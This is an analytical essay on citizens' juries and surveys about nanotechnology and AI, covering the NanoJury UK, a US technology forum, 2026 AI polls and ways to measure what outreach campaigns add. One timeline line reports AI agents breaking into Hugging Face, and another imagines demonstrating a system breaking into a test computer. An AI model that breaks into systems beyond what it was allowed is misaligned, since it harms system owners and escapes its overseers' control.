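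The organisers did not survey the jurors before and after, so there is little evidence about how their views changed. Four jurors presented the results in London that September. According to NanoJury UK's report of the event (2005), they said that learning more had not made them more negative, and some were enthusiastic. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who studied the jury as it met, concluded that scientists and businesses need not fear that consulting the public will bring out only worries.

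Officials did very little with the result. The Department of Trade and Industry promised a reply "in the short term", but Singh later wrote in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* that no reply had come and nobody had explained why. People at the London event had already noticed that no part of government thought the jury's broader questions were its responsibility. The press also took little interest. The physicist Richard Jones, writing in Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, partly blamed *The Guardian*, which had dropped its weekly science section. He also suspected that a different verdict would have had much more coverage, which, if true, suggests that sensible verdicts get less attention than frightened ones.

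### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The American forum of March 2008 was larger, and its organisers measured far more. It adapted the consensus conference, a Danish method in which a small panel of citizens studies a technology and agrees on recommendations. Thirteen people in Wisconsin had tried this on nanotechnology over three Sundays at the Madison Area Citizen Consensus Conference (2005). Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, report that 74 people, each paid $500, took part at six universities from New Hampshire to California.

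The subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to extend people's physical and mental abilities. Participants read a 61-page booklet, which an official of the Danish Board of Technology and an American policy expert had checked for balance. They met in person for a weekend, then joined the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts. Each site's group then met for a second weekend to write its report.

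All six groups doubted that existing regulation was good enough, and all wanted the public to have more information. Five of the six wanted fair access to enhancements, international safety standards, and priority for research on treating disease over research on enhancing healthy people. Five also wanted public and private investment to continue.

Participants answered the same questions before and after. Their views on the risks and benefits of enhancement changed as follows.

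| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks equal benefits | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

Either side could cite this table in its favor, because the share expecting more benefit than risk doubled while the share expecting more risk than benefit more than quadrupled. Most of the change came from people who started without an opinion. Among respondents with an opinion, the share who saw more benefit than risk fell from about 51% to 47%, and the share who saw more risk rose from 13% to 29%. Only 68 people answered the second time, down from 85, and Cobb did not find the overall shift statistically significant.

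The share of participants who were worried rose from 65% to 80%, but 98% were hopeful both times. They also became more selective. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%, while opposition to wires that would carry information from one brain to another rose from 30% to 51%.

The forum also directly tested the deficit model. Participants answered an average of 4 out of 6 factual questions correctly at the start and 5.3 at the end, and they became much more confident in their correct answers. But Cobb found that people's knowledge did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. He thought the questions might have covered the wrong facts. One asked what a "transhumanist" is, and knowing the answer doesn't help anyone judge whether an implant is safe. Another possible explanation is that people based their opinions on values and trust, as Mody would expect.

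Groups can also change people's minds through social pressure. If that had happened, each group's average opinion would have moved further in the direction it already leaned, and its members would have become more alike. On risks and benefits, only one of the six groups moved that way, and not significantly. This is reassuring, but the groups had no more than 15 members each, so Cobb could have missed a moderate effect. He also warned that people may have yielded less to pressure because the subject was new to them and they had no strong opinions to defend.

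The forum had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the discussion added. The organisers could have sent the booklet to another 74 people and asked them the same questions a month later. Cobb acknowledged that a cheaper method might have worked as well.

By the end, participants felt more able to take part in politics but slightly less able to influence it. Cobb's explanation, that nobody in power had promised to listen, is probably right. In Denmark the organisers take a panel's recommendations to parliament. The American organisers had promised only to circulate the reports widely. In March 2009 several researchers also briefed a group of members of Congress interested in nanotechnology. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* confirms that the forum had no formal link to policymakers' decisions, although the recruiters had told people that the aim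 was to advise policymakers.

### Who takes part and who chooses the evidence

Even a random jury of 16 would be a poor opinion poll, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, and neither exercise used a random sample. More than 350 people applied for the American forum, but only 11% were Republicans. Republicans made up 9% of the panel, compared with 27% of the country, and 31% of the panel had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of the country. The organisers tried to keep out people with an agenda, but the Foresight Institute's *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology* reports that they selected one of the institute's own senior associates.

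Recruitment can affect a project's findings. A British project called Small Talk reached more than 1,200 people through 20 events, mostly lectures and debates. Its audiences were keener on nanotechnology than participants in other projects, and Gavelin and colleagues suggested this was because most had come out of an interest in science. Small Talk received £49,900, not counting what its hosts spent on each event. The NanoJury, which involved 16 people, had cost £45,000 by June 2005. With that much money, an organiser must choose between reaching many people briefly and spending much longer with a small group.

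The organisers also decide what participants hear. Singh, who worked on the NanoJury, thought its members had "little more than a passive role" in the nanotechnology sessions because the organisers chose the witnesses. In the first half of the jury, members had helped to find their own. One nanotechnology witness described how mobile phones had affected poor communities in Uganda. Some jurors then recommended that companies everywhere ration people's use of communication technology, an idea they were unlikely to have had in West Yorkshire without her testimony.

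The American booklet shows how much a description can matter. It included an invented scene about a brain chip that feeds people information while they sleep. The chip keeps its owners awake, so they have to sleep with a magnetic cage locked to their head and neck. Support for such implants fell from 37% to 26%. Participants may have objected to the implant itself or only to the cage. Cobb's test for social pressure can't detect the effect of the description, because all six groups read the same booklet.

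Organisers can reduce the problem by sharing control with their opponents. Greenpeace and a nanotechnology centre both backed the NanoJury, and a panel with varied interests supervised the evidence. Its backers still interpreted the results differently afterwards. In *NanoJury UK*, Parr concluded that the jurors wanted "a cautionary approach not a dash for cash", and made clear that this was his own reading. The jurors did want careful testing, but they were equally united in wanting jobs.

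### Asking early

Upstream engagement is difficult because it happens before companies have invested heavily, when the public can still change a technology's direction but has little to judge. Once products are on sale, people know what they think of them, but changing anything is much harder. The NanoJury's recommendations were so general partly because "nanotechnology" covered everything from sunscreen to solar cells.

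A narrower question can help officials understand what the public wants. In 2006 another British project asked 13 people in east London whether anyone should use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. After three workshops, they answered that nobody should until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. They also wanted companies to publish their test results, good or bad. Some participants took this advice to the environment ministry.

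Singh's deeper objection was that the scientists and officials paid attention only to what the jurors said about nanotechnology, even though the jurors chose crime and young people when they could pick the topic. He thought science policy should begin with people's problems instead of asking them to comment on somebody else's invention. That would be awkward for advocates of a technology that doesn't exist yet, since hardly anyone would choose nanofactories as the subject of ten evenings of discussion.

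### Applying the method to AI

According to Mody, the European Union had by 2018 extended the approach behind these exercises from nanotechnology to other fields, including AI. Outreach groups have also borrowed parts of it. The online course from Foresight and the Future of Life Institute, which lets participants form their own picture of a good future, is closer to deliberation than advertising. But both organisations have strong views about AI, and participants can finish the course without having to reach agreement with anyone who disagrees with them.

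Soares's evening at Harvard included critical questions, as a deliberation would, but it had one main speaker and lasted about an hour, whereas the NanoJury heard from six witnesses and met for 25 hours. The Harvard survey can show how an audience responds to an advocate under questioning, but a jury that also heard from his opponents might have changed its views less, or in the other direction.

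A jury on AI would have an advantage over the nanotechnology panels because its members could try the technology instead of reading fictional scenes about it. An organiser could demonstrate a helpful assistant and a system breaking into a test computer. MIRI would object that neither shows a superintelligence, so jurors would still have to judge the greatest danger from argument alone. Jurors would also arrive with firmer opinions than people had about nanotechnology in 2008, so Cobb's reassuring result on social pressure may not hold.

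Campaigners who want a ban should be prepared for a jury to recommend something milder. The NanoJury and the American forum both wanted research to continue under closer supervision. The east London group came closer to a ban, but its question was about one use. A jury on AI would probably give a clearer answer if its organisers asked whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, rather than what it thinks about AI. Before recruiting anyone, the organisers should also find an official willing to promise a reply by a fixed date.

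## Measuring what the public learned

The organisers of a citizens' jury can question every member, but finding out what a whole country has learned takes a survey. Surveys can show fairly well what people think at a particular moment, but they are much worse at showing why, which is what an outreach group most needs to know.

### The first nanotechnology surveys

In 2004 Michael Cobb, who later evaluated the National Citizens' Technology Forum, and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 40% expected it to bring more benefits than risks (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), a review for NISE Net of 20 studies, adds that about another 40% expected benefits and risks to be equal. On average, respondents answered one of three true-or-false questions correctly. Guessing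 would have averaged one and a half, so many people must have either declined to guess or believed something false.

The Foresight Institute saw these results as a success for its own outreach. In its press release *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), Christine Peterson said that Foresight's messages had "come through loud and clear". Foresight had been telling people to expect huge medical advances and to worry more about deliberate abuse than about runaway nanobots. When interviewers asked people to choose the most important of five benefits, 57% chose medicine. Asked which of five risks was most important to avoid, 32% chose loss of privacy, 24% an arms race, 19% nanoparticles building up in the body, 14% economic disruption and 12% self-replicating nanobots.

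The answers matched Foresight's messages, but most respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Someone who has never heard the word can still prefer a cure for disease to "cheaper, longer-lasting consumer products", which was another of the five benefits. To claim credit, Foresight would have needed to show that people who had come across its material answered differently from similar people who had not.

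The survey is better evidence about grey goo. Scientists had feared that Drexler's scenario and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* would turn the public against their work, but few respondents chose nanobots as the main danger. Only 8% had read or talked about *Prey*, and their views on risks and benefits did not differ significantly from other people's. In another 2004 survey, of 706 Americans, 16% agreed that nanotechnology might lead to an uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots. The scare had therefore not taken hold by 2004, though it might have if more people had heard of it.

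Hardly any of these surveys asked about molecular manufacturing. Most people did not know the word "nanotechnology", so interviewers usually had to define it first. Cobb and Macoubrie defined it as manipulating materials at the level of atoms and molecules, which could describe either a nanofactory or a stain-resistant coating. A 2001 internet survey came closer to Drexler's meaning by describing technology that builds structures, materials and machines "atom by atom". Almost six in ten of its 3,909 respondents agreed that humans would benefit. Fewer than one in ten agreed that technologies including this one were threatening to make humans an endangered species, a statement that echoed Bill Joy's article in *Wired*. The respondents had volunteered for the survey, so they were probably keener on technology than most people.

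British pollsters asked people to define nanotechnology themselves. Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004) reports that 29% had heard of it and 19% could offer any definition, right or wrong.

### Four years of the same question

Every year from 2006 to 2009, Hart Research Associates polled about 1,000 American adults on how much they had heard about nanotechnology. Its report *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009) gives the results for all four years.

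| Year | A lot or some | Just a little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| 2007 | 27% | 29% | 42% |
| 2008 | 24% | 26% | 49% |
| 2009 | 31% | 31% | 37% |

With samples of this size, a change of less than about four points between two years could easily be chance, so the share who had heard a lot or some was effectively the same in 2009 as in 2006. Yet by then NISE Net had begun its work with museums, and *Poll reveals public awareness of nanotech stuck at low level* (2007) reports that the number of consumer products using nanotechnology more than doubled in a single year, to over 500.

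Polls like these can detect a large change. From 2008 to 2009, Hart found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot or some about synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, rose from 9% to 22%. But they would miss the effect of a programme that taught one American adult in fifty what a nanometre is, even though that would be more than four million people. A flat line therefore shows that the museums did not make nanotechnology widely familiar, but not that they taught nobody anything.

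In 2009 Terre Satterfield of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a university press release about the study, reports that people who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one. However, 44% had no opinion, which surprised the researchers because people usually have an opinion about a new technology even if they know little about it. Satterfield concluded that judgements "could go either way".

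### Whether knowing more made people like it

People who had heard more about nanotechnology tended to like it more, so its supporters hoped the rest of the public would come to like it as they learned about it. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues called this the "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), a journal article about their experiment to test it.

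*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers recruited 1,862 Americans in December 2006 and divided them into two groups. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one about risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

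The researchers also asked 30 questions about how people thought society should work. They used the answers to identify groups including "hierarchical individualists", who accept differences in rank and dislike interference with markets, and "egalitarian communitarians", who distrust business and want more equality and shared responsibility.

| Group | Average with definition only | Average with both paragraphs | Difference |
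|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information moved the two cultural groups in opposite directions, so the overall average showed no effect. Members of the two groups who had read only the definition held similar views, but those who had read the same two paragraphs were divided along group lines.

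Kahan and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that familiarity had made people favourable. Among those who read only the definition, 81% of the people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits greater than its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have changed their views on those. More likely, some people have an outlook that makes them both relaxed about risk and curious about new inventions.

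Hart's 2007 poll shows why the comparison group was useful. Interviewers asked people for their opinion, read them a short statement of benefits and risks, and asked again. Among those who had never heard of nanotechnology, the share who thought the risks greater rose from 4% to 31%. Kahan and colleagues adapted their paragraphs from Hart's 2006 poll but found no overall move towards risk. Hart also let people say that they were unsure or that risks and benefits were equal, while all four of Kahan's answers took a side. Some of the rise in Hart's poll probably came from people who had no opinion at first and felt they ought to have one after hearing the statement.

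The split Kahan and colleagues found was real but small. The gap between the two groups changed by 0.32 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, an average of fewer than 100 for each of the study's four cultural types. The researchers also compared many pairs of groups and used a lenient test for differences only in the predicted direction. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information doesn't necessarily bring people together, but only a rough guide to how far such information might drive them apart.

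Other studies suggest that the same facts affect people differently. In a later national survey by Cobb, announced by NC State, adding risks to a message about benefits raised support among people who had heard of nanotechnology and slightly lowered it among people who had not. Besley (2010) reviewed the field in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* and found that awareness was sometimes associated with more favourable opinions, but that trust, general attitudes to science and overall worldview also played key roles in shaping opinions.

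### What Americans think about AI

Pollsters no longer have to explain what AI is, and most of their respondents have an opinion about it. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

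Most people also want rules for AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for these companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. But many doubt that politicians will regulate AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, and in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

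The wording of a question affects figures like these. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents held that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) accounted for 99% of its respondents. Among people who took a position, 75% in the Pew survey (63 ÷ 84) thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Over those seven months, concern therefore appears steady if all respondents are counted and ten points lower if only those who took a position are. Neither comparison is reliable, because people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

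Small changes in wording can affect poll results even when the same firm asks the question. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, 71% of Democrats agreed, but only 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents did, so the national figure must have been below 71%. The drop is unlikely to reflect a real change in opinion over three weeks.

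### Concern without salience

Most voters might support a law to keep AI under human control, but the finding that eight in ten people want such control doesn't establish this, because the question didn't require them to give anything up. AP-NORC asked about six possible aims for AI policy, including some that could conflict, such as protecting workers and promoting innovation. Nearly half or more of adults rated each aim as highly important. The published shares imply that the average person gave that rating to at least three of the six.

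More importantly, all six aims were about AI, so the poll can't show how salient AI is to the public. To measure that, a pollster has to compare AI with people's other concerns, ideally by asking an open question such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", because a list that includes AI would remind them of it.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how important it is to keep AI under human control, and 800 say it is very important. She then asks which issue will decide their vote, and 400 name the cost of living, 250 healthcare, 20 AI and 330 something else. The two results don't conflict. If a campaign then raised the 800 to 850, a legislator would have no new reason to act, but would start to notice if the 20 rose to 70.

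When pollsters make people choose their biggest concern about AI, everyday costs tend to come first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% chose higher electricity bills, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. The question covered only AI and its data centres, so it can't show how AI ranks against healthcare. But it suggests that the AI concerns most likely to decide votes have little to do with superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed.

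### What could have changed people's minds about AI

Advocates want to know how much of this concern they created. A first step is to compare the dates of their campaigns with those of the polls and other events.

| Date | Campaigns and events | Poll results |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book (September) and the Statement on Superintelligence (October) | Daily personal use of AI rises from 14% to 21% |
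| February and March 2026 | Soares's talk at Harvard | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly; views of AI have soured since April 2025 |
| May 2026 | Local disputes over data centres | 71% say AI is moving too fast |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic; company leaders call for a slowdown | 64% say AI is developing too fast; 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival |
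| November 2026 | MIRI's "do not accept" film | |

MIRI's film came out after all these polls, so it can't have affected them. The Hugging Face attack can't have created the majority who think AI is moving too fast, because that majority already existed in February. The attack may have made people more afraid of losing control of AI, as the Chernobyl accident turned people against nuclear power. To find out, a pollster would need answers to the same question from before and after July, but Quinnipiac's 73% is a single reading from September. Most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of the attack.

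The book and the Statement on Superintelligence came before views soured, so they could have contributed, but they probably reached too few people to have had a large direct effect. Raising concern by three percentage points across the United States means changing the minds of about eight million adults. 80,000 Hours' film about *AI 2027* got 8.9 million views, but even it could have done that alone only if nearly every view had persuaded a different American adult. Outreach can also work indirectly, through journalists, politicians and conversations between friends, but nobody has measured how large that effect is.

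Americans also began using AI more at about the same time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. The Quinnipiac University Poll released in March 2026 found that people were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. This doesn't show that using AI worries people, just as familiarity with nanotechnology had not made people like it. Improvements in AI could have caused both trends by making it more useful and more alarming. A researcher could learn more by following the same people for a year and checking whether those who started using AI became more worried than those who didn't.

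Job worries show the clearest trend, because Gallup reported how a single measure changed over time. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, did not need campaigners to explain this danger to him, and imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on his motorway. But fear of losing a job can't explain all the concern about AI, since far more people think AI is developing too fast than expect to lose their own job.

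Most of the change in opinion probably came from what people saw AI do and what they feared it would do to their work and electricity bills. Outreach may have helped people put those worries into words, or persuaded some of the scientists and executives whose warnings reached the news. The polls can't separate these influences because the influences all grew stronger in the same two years.

### Estimating what a campaign added

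Organizers can separate a campaign's effect from other influences by leaving some places out. For example, a group could run advertisements about AI risk in one region and do nothing in a similar one. A pollster would ask people in both regions, before and after the campaign, whether they are concerned about AI.

| Region | Concerned before | Concerned after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the campaign | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
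| Without the campaign | 48% | 57% | 9 points |

If the group polled only the first region, it would credit its campaign with the full 12-point rise in concern. But concern also rose by 9 points in the region without a campaign, so the campaign's estimated effect is 12 − 9 = 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It doesn't require the two regions to start at the same level of concern.

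The comparison assumes that concern would have risen by the same amount in both regions without the campaign. Suppose a company announced a data centre in the first region during the campaign, and the resulting argument would have raised concern there by 11 points even without the campaign. The campaign's true effect would then be only 1 point. The same problem arises if the group chose the first region because people there were already becoming interested in AI.

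The campaign must also reach only people in the first region. If people in the second region saw the advertisements online, and this caused 2 of the 9 points by which their concern rose, then concern would have risen by only 7 points without the campaign, and its true effect in the first region was 5 points. Finally, the pollster has to ask the same question in the same way each time and choose respondents by the same method. Switching from Pew's question to AP-NORC's halfway through could create or hide a difference much larger than 3 points.

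Even if all these assumptions hold, the estimate may be mostly due to chance. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could be from −3 to +9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point effect, the pollster would need about 8,700 people in each poll, or almost 35,000 interviews. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, because people's earlier answers account for much of the variation between them.

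Two regions are too few to rule out the effect of unrelated local events. A better plan is to take 40 towns, choose 20 at random for the campaign, and compare the average change in the two groups. This would be difficult for a YouTube video that anyone can watch, but fairly easy for advertisements bought town by town. MIRI could test its short film this way by showing it only in cinemas in randomly chosen towns for the first few weeks.

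### Concern and understanding

People can become more concerned about AI without learning more about it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI. The share who said a great deal or a good amount went from 47% to 45%, and the share who said hardly anything went from 17% to 19%. Between the two polls, the bestselling book and the Statement on Superintelligence came out and people's views of AI grew worse, but they did not feel any better informed.

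People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of what they know. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may say they know "a great deal" without having heard of superintelligence, while someone who has just read a difficult book about it may give a more modest answer. Besley similarly criticized the nanotechnology surveys, most of which asked people how aware they were instead of testing their knowledge.

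Test scores can also overstate what people know. In the 2004 survey of 706 Americans, people correctly answered an average of four out of six true-or-false questions about nanotechnology. Someone who knew only two of the answers and guessed the other four would also average four, because half the guesses would be right. People had apparently picked up the publicity without the science. They did no better than chance on whether a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, although they did better than chance on the statement that nanotechnology was the next industrial revolution.

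The same could be true of AI, but none of these 2026 results from AP-NORC, Gallup, Pew or Quinnipiac shows whether people can explain what AGI is or why some researchers fear it. Holden Karnofsky worried that listeners would remember that AI is powerful and forget why it might be dangerous. A poll that asks only about concern can't detect that mistake, since a person who wants their own country to win the race may be just as concerned as one who wants to stop it.

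A pollster could test understanding without requiring agreement by asking a question such as "Why do some researchers think superintelligent AI might kill everyone?" The answer choices might be that the AI would hate people, that it would pursue goals of its own that conflict with human survival, that it would use up the world's electricity, or that it would break down. Someone who thinks the researchers are wrong can still correctly choose the second answer.

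The pollster would then need to allow for guessing. If 40% choose the right answer from four options, only about 20% know it, because a quarter of the remaining 80% would guess correctly. A campaign could ask this question in its polls before and after the advertisements run, both in the towns with advertisements and in those without. It should also report results separately for Democrats and Republicans, who already differ by 22 points on whether AI is developing too fast, because an unchanged average could hide the two groups moving apart, as in Kahan's experiment.
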